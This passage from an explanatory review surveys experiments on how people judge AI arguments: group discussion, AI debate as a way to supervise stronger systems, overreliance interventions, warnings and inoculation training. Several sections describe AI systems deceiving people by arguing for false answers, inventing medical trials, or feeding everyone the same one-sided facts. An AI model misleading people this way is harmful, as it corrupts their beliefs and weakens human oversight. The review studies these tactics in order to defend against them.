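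*Getting it right* (Burdea and Woon, 2025) tested claims of this kind with 250 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Groups of five voted on statements about politics and general knowledge, half of them true, and each member earned a dollar if the majority was right. Some groups could exchange text messages for up to three minutes before voting. Burdea and Woon classed the statements as easy, medium or hard by how many people had leaned towards the right answer beforehand. The table shows how often votes were correct.

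| | Hard | Medium | Easy | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual votes, no chat | 33% | 52% | 77% | 52% |
| Individual votes, after chat | 44% | 57% | 81% | 60% |
| Group majority, no chat | 22% | 52% | 92% | 53% |
| Group majority, after chat | 44% | 56% | 83% | 60% |

Overall, chatting made groups more accurate (p = 0.027), and most of the improvement was on hard statements. Even on those, the groups did much worse than the truth-wins benchmark, which predicts 86% accuracy when a third of people are right. Many of the people who voted correctly were probably guessing, so they couldn't show the rest of their group why the answer was right.

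On easy statements, chatting made individual votes slightly more accurate but group decisions less accurate. This can happen because a majority vote works best when people make separate mistakes. If five people are each right 77% of the time and vote independently, the majority will be correct about 92% of the time, which is what happened without chat. After chatting, 65% to 70% of votes were unanimous, compared with 15% to 20% otherwise. When everyone votes the same way, the majority is only as accurate as a single member, and the last row of the table is close to the accuracy of individual votes after chat. Burdea and Woon suggest another explanation, that members spread doubt about answers they would have got right.

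The effect varied greatly between statements. After chatting, every group rejected the false claim that Rome hosted the 1896 Olympics (Athens did). But every group also rejected a senator's claim that 90% of Americans wanted background checks to cover more gun sales, which fact-checkers had rated true.

### Judging news together

In *Thinking together*, Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026) compared discussion with solitary thought. They asked 111 students to rate two real and two fake stories from 1 ("most likely false") to 6 ("most likely true"). The students then discussed one story of each kind for six minutes in groups of three, wrote down their own arguments about the other two, and rated all four again. The next table shows their average accuracy, with the ratings of fake stories reversed so that 6 is always best.

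| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fake stories, discussed in groups | 3.84 | 4.35 |
| Fake stories, written about alone | 3.88 | 4.08 (not distinguishable from no change) |
| Real stories, both methods | 3.30 | 3.15 (not distinguishable from no change) |

Discussion improved judgments of fake stories more than writing did, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Students didn't simply follow their partners. Of the 45 whose partners had started out more accurate, 30 improved, while only 16 of the 44 whose partners had started out less accurate got worse. In four groups, all three members believed the fake story at first, but 5 of these 12 students rejected it after discussion, which is the opposite of polarisation.

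Some of the improvement may come from general suspicion, because ratings of real stories also fell slightly. Carbone and colleagues doubt this, since students who discussed a fake story first also did better on the one they later considered alone. But suspicion raised by the discussion could have carried over too. The question is harder to settle because one of the real stories was a newspaper article claiming that reusing surgical masks does more harm than wearing none, which a careful reader might reasonably doubt.

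The study also didn't compare discussion with combining separate votes. Jia, Lee and colleagues (2024) made that comparison with social media posts in *Collaboration, crowdsourcing, and misinformation*. Groups that collaborated were better than individuals at detecting false posts, but no better than simulated groups that took the majority of separate judgments. Allen and colleagues also got good results from politically balanced crowds whose members never spoke to each other. For a platform that wants to label false posts, collecting votes is cheaper than organizing discussions and probably about as accurate. But discussion might also teach people why a post is false, which voting doesn't do.

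Groups are also slightly better than individuals at detecting spoken lies. Nicholas Epley, one of the researchers who found this, cautions in Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport* that the effects are small and variable.

### When the false argument comes from an AI

In all these experiments, people discussed problems and claims with other people, so the results are only indirect evidence about arguments from an AI. In the conversations Jones and colleagues pooled, the AI persuaded 71% of people who disagreed with it when it argued for a false answer. If it had a 71% chance of persuading each of five such people, independently, at least one would hold out 82% of the time, but a majority would hold out only 15% of the time. A majority vote would therefore usually favor the false answer, while a discussion would give anyone who held out a chance to win back the others.

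Whether that works depends on Laughlin and Ellis's conditions. If the AI argued for the false answer to the sourdough problem, the person who held out could work through the doubling with the others. If the AI cited an invented medical trial, that person might know the trial never took place but be unable to prove it during the discussion.

When no member can refute the argument, p is zero and so is the truth-wins benchmark, however large the group. The group might still find a flaw in the reasoning together. Three of Trouche and colleagues' groups solved the problem about Paul and Linda although no member had solved it alone. But five people who have never heard of a trial can't discover by talking that it is fictitious. At most, they can notice that none of them can confirm it and decide that they don't know. That would protect them from the false claim, but they would also withhold judgment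 on a true claim if its evidence was unfamiliar.

Discussion is especially risky if everyone has heard the same argument, because each member's agreement looks to the others like independent support even though it all comes from one source. An AI that misleads with true statements can also create a hidden profile by telling everyone the same favourable facts. Those facts are then the most likely to come up, while only one member may know a fact against the claim. PsyPost's *Misinformation on social media leads to ineffective voting decisions, study suggests* describes a laboratory experiment in which allowing misinformation to circulate among voters worsened the group's decisions and made people less likely to interact, so they had fewer chances to correct each other.

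An AI in the discussion might also act like a confident member who is wrong, since Claude wrote more and sounded surer than human persuaders in Liu and colleagues' quiz. The AI could answer each objection immediately, making it harder for a hesitant person with the right answer to be heard. If the AI were right, the same abilities would help the group.

People who have each talked to the AI separately have an advantage over people who read the same text, because they can check its answers against each other. An AI that invents evidence may attribute it to a university in one conversation and to a government laboratory in another, and the group could notice the contradiction even if no member knows anything about the subject.

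## What helps people judge an AI's argument correctly?

The best-tested measure is to have a second AI argue the other side. In most experiments, people judged more accurately after hearing two opposing AIs than after hearing one that might be wrong. Short warnings make people harder to persuade, but they may reduce the effect of true arguments as much as that of false ones.

### One adviser or two opponents

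A careful reader can't tell from a one-sided argument what it leaves out, but an opponent can point it out. In the earlier example, a reader who heard the three facts in favour of a theory but none of the five against it ended up 89% sure of it. If an opponent adds three of the missing facts, the reader's confidence falls back to 50%, and if the opponent adds all five, it falls to 20%, which is correct given all the facts. This works without the reader knowing more or thinking harder, but only if the opponent is competent and honest.

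In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, the honest side should usually win. Researchers compare debate with a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The judge can question the adviser but doesn't know which answer is right.

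*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested human judges on hard questions about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. Advisers and debaters could read the stories and show the judge short quotes that the software marked as genuine. When people argued, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued, the figures were 78% and 80%, too close to distinguish. GPT-4 was less convincing than people when arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued alone for a wrong answer, compared with 60% when a person did.

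*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of questions and a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, which submitted the most persuasive of 16 drafts. This time debate had a clear advantage.

| Share of correct judgments | No help | One AI adviser | Two AI debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

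Human judges did no better when they could question the debaters than when they only read a transcript.

### What happens as the persuaders improve?

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI was, mainly by changing the model and the number of drafts it could choose from. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did, because the advisers improved most at arguing for wrong answers.

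The evidence for human judges is weaker. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, replacing GPT-4 with skilled human debaters raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debates and lowered it from 80% to 74% when judges heard only one adviser. The pattern is the same, but the changes are small, and human debaters differ from GPT-4 in more than skill.

If the pattern holds, an opponent could keep the truth advantage from shrinking as AI systems get better at arguing. But Khan and colleagues warn that their results depend on verified quotes. Without verified quotes, a debater could make up a different version of the story, and the judge couldn't tell which version was real.

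An opponent may also not make up for a very large gap in ability between the judge and the AI. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, which compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success in all four games fell as the stronger system improved.

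To help judges, debate also needs enough time and a skilled debater on the honest side. When judges in Michael and colleagues' human debates got the answer wrong, the honest side had failed to use important evidence well 46% of the time. In 25% of these cases, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People don't have strong views about an unfamiliar science fiction story, so *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested claims about COVID-19 on 68 people, half with mainstream views of the disease and half with sceptical ones. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued with the help of reference sources, and each session took about 11 minutes. The table shows how often people were right before and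 after the session.

| | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Mainstream views | 63% → 56% | 64% → 71% |
| Sceptical views | 59% → 64% | 62% → 69% |

In a study by Rahman and colleagues, debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both people with mainstream views and sceptics. The 15-point improvement they report for people with mainstream views is the gap between that group's final scores after debate (71%) and after hearing from a single adviser (56%). Debate's lead over the adviser was larger in this group because the adviser made them less accurate. Among sceptics, the lead could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

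An opponent may have helped people only by making them harder to persuade of anything. The next table therefore separates the wrong answers people corrected from the right answers they abandoned.

| Confidence at first | Corrected a wrong answer: one adviser | Corrected a wrong answer: debate | Abandoned a right answer: one adviser | Abandoned a right answer: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 62% | 41% | 12% |
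| Moderate | 47% | 50% | 36% | 20% |
| High | 42% | 33% | 27% | 13% |

People abandoned far fewer right answers after a debate, however confident they were. None of the differences in how often they corrected wrong answers is statistically significant. Debate therefore seems to have protected people from false arguments without making them much less open to true ones, though very confident people may have become somewhat less open. The 896 sessions came from only 68 people, so a few unusual participants could have affected these figures.

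After a debate, AI judges were right 78.5% of the time when they role-played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, and 69.8% of the time when they did not.

### When is a single adviser better?

The single adviser in these experiments was wrong half the time by design. Most AI systems are right more often than that on most subjects, and an opponent who attacks a correct answer can do harm.

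Rahman and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of when debate is worthwhile. People ended up with the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the single adviser was right and in 37% when it was wrong. If the adviser is right with probability q, people's accuracy is

0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

This reaches 70%, the figure for debate, when q is about 0.7. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, people would be right about 79% of the time, more often than after a debate. The calculation assumes that people would respond the same way to a more reliable adviser. It suggests that an opponent is most useful when the AI is often wrong or when someone may have told the AI to mislead.

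### A newer model and less familiar subjects

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Its 507 participants judged claims about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. About half started with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58% (p = 0.028), while a single adviser made no clear difference (51% before, 49% after).

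The result is weaker evidence than it looks. The people who read a debate started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so some of their improvement could come from luckier guesses the second time. The percentages imply that about 90 people read a debate and about 80 had a single adviser. With groups that small, the final nine-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Even 58% is much lower than the 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Claude had only 100 words per turn and no source text to quote from, so judges could verify little. Combining judges' votes helped more than discussion did. When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. In a separate condition, discussing the debate after reading it hardly changed people's accuracy (63% before the discussion, 62% after).

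Debate helped some AI judges and hurt others. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while a small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. Results with AI judges are therefore a poor guide to how people will do.

All four teams measured accuracy at the end of the session, so they could not tell whether people still held the corrected beliefs a week later. Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate on one claim helped people judge a related one. Accuracy on the related claim was 58%, which was not distinguishable from guessing.

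### Making people think before they accept advice

Another approach is to interrupt people before they accept what an AI tells them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff may have to complete a checklist, pause, or name an alternative diagnosis before they act. The aim is to reduce overreliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines as accepting an AI's output when it is wrong or leaving a decision to AI when that is inappropriate.

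*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three interventions to reduce overreliance on AI with AI systems that simply explained their advice. One intervention required people to make their own decision before they saw the AI's recommendation. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), this reduced overreliance, but people disliked it. The later study tried the same idea in a writing task. Writing their own response first did not protect people's work from the AI's errors, and they relied on the AI more when they no longer had to write first. The researchers suspect that people were trying to save effort.

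Accepting less wrong advice is only an improvement if people don't also reject too much right advice. Suppose that requiring people to answer before they see the AI's advice reduces their acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 45%, and of right advice from 90% to 85%. On questions with two possible answers, the requirement prevents 15 errors per 100 pieces of wrong advice and causes 5 per 100 pieces of right advice, so it improves accuracy only if more than a quarter of the advice is wrong. Researchers often measure reliance by how often people switch to the AI's answer, but this doesn't show whether accuracy improves unless they report right and wrong advice separately.

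*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that most of this research also used systems that recommend an option or predict a label. An AI that argues is harder to resist. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, everyone answered before hearing from the AI, yet when it was wrong, it still persuaded most of those who disagreed with it. Rahman and colleagues' participants also answered first, and a mistaken adviser persuaded them to abandon about half of the right answers it disputed. Neither study tested whether people do worse without answering first, so doing so may help, but it clearly isn't enough to keep people from being misled.

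*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research in which an AI's explanations made people more willing to accept its recommendations, whether right or wrong. Sources were more useful because they helped people reject wrong answers. However, both explanations and sources could make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. A source helps only if the reader has time to check it.

People judged logic more accurately when an AI framed its explanations as questions, according to *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), as cited in *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025). Such questions could help people notice faulty logic, but not invented evidence.

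### Warnings that an AI may be trying to persuade

A warning takes much less time than a debate. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning was that AI systems can sound confident without being accurate, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. Participants then discussed a political topic with an AI that tried to change their views.

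The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about two points on a 100-point scale. Additionally telling people which side the AI would take made no measurable difference. People's general trust in AI did not clearly fall, which Orchinik and Rand consider a sign that the warning specifically affected persuasion. But the topics were political opinions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so the experiments can't show whether the warning made people more discerning. The preprint recommends testing this in future research.

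Like feedback on an AI's accuracy, a warning can change how much people trust the AI without helping them judge a particular argument. If a warning halved the effect of every argument, it would also halve the truth advantage that Jones and colleagues found, from 10 percentage points to 5. With an AI that is right in half of all disagreements, people would then end up with the right answer 52.5% of the time instead of 55%.

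Some evidence suggests that accurate arguments still persuade people who are warned beforehand. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), GPT-4 presented evidence against conspiracy theories that people believed. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its effect. The only change that substantially weakened it was telling the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments.

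Together, the two results don't establish that warnings weaken bad arguments more than good ones. Only 132 people in *Just the Facts* received the notice, and the researchers had planned for groups large enough to detect a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller reduction. Their notice also revealed the AI's aim without saying that its information might be one-sided. A proper test would give the same warning to everyone who gets one, and randomly assign the AI to argue for true or false claims. Both teams measured beliefs right after the conversation, so these experiments don't show how long a warning's effect lasts.

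### Teaching people the tactics

Training can go further than a warning by showing people how persuaders mislead. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) recommends letting people experience AI failures in a controlled setting. The paper draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. He proposed that exposure to a weakened argument builds resistance to stronger ones, much as a vaccine does against disease. An analysis of many inoculation experiments found that the resistance extends to arguments the training didn't cover. This helps protect people from false arguments, but it would be harmful if it also made them resist true ones.

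In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) cite a reanalysis which found that games teaching manipulation techniques made people more sceptical but no better at telling true claims from false ones. Guo and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in an experiment with 749 Americans. Some participants learned about 13 groups of persuasion tactics, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear, and practised spotting them in three claims. The full version of the training also included a reminder that a persuasive tactic doesn't make a claim false. Everyone then rated the believability of 20 claims about recent events on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o had written all the false claims.

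The table shows how much the full training widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims, compared with no training.

| | Change in gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | +0.23 | not distinguishable from zero |
| Unfamiliar topics | +0.42 | 0.03 to 0.80 |
| Familiar topics | +0.04 | −0.43 to 0.50 |

Average belief in true claims was almost identical with and without training, so the training did not make people more suspicious of everything. However, the average gain could be due to chance, so the main result was negative. The gain on unfamiliar topics is more promising, since people who know little about a subject have the fewest other ways to spot a false argument. An accuracy prompt, tested for comparison, made no clear difference on either measure.

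The reminder may be important. When Guo and colleagues gave the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash similar training without the reminder, it rated true claims as less believable and false ones about the same. With the reminder, it rated true claims as more believable and false ones as less believable. The experiment with people did not show the same harm from leaving the reminder out.

The participants rated short claims soon after training, so the study doesn't show whether the training lasts or works against a long argument. Many of the tactics are also easier to spot in a social media post than in a calm conversation. An AI that cites an invented medical trial in neutral language may not appeal to fear or other emotions, and its appeal to authority looks the same as one based on a real trial.
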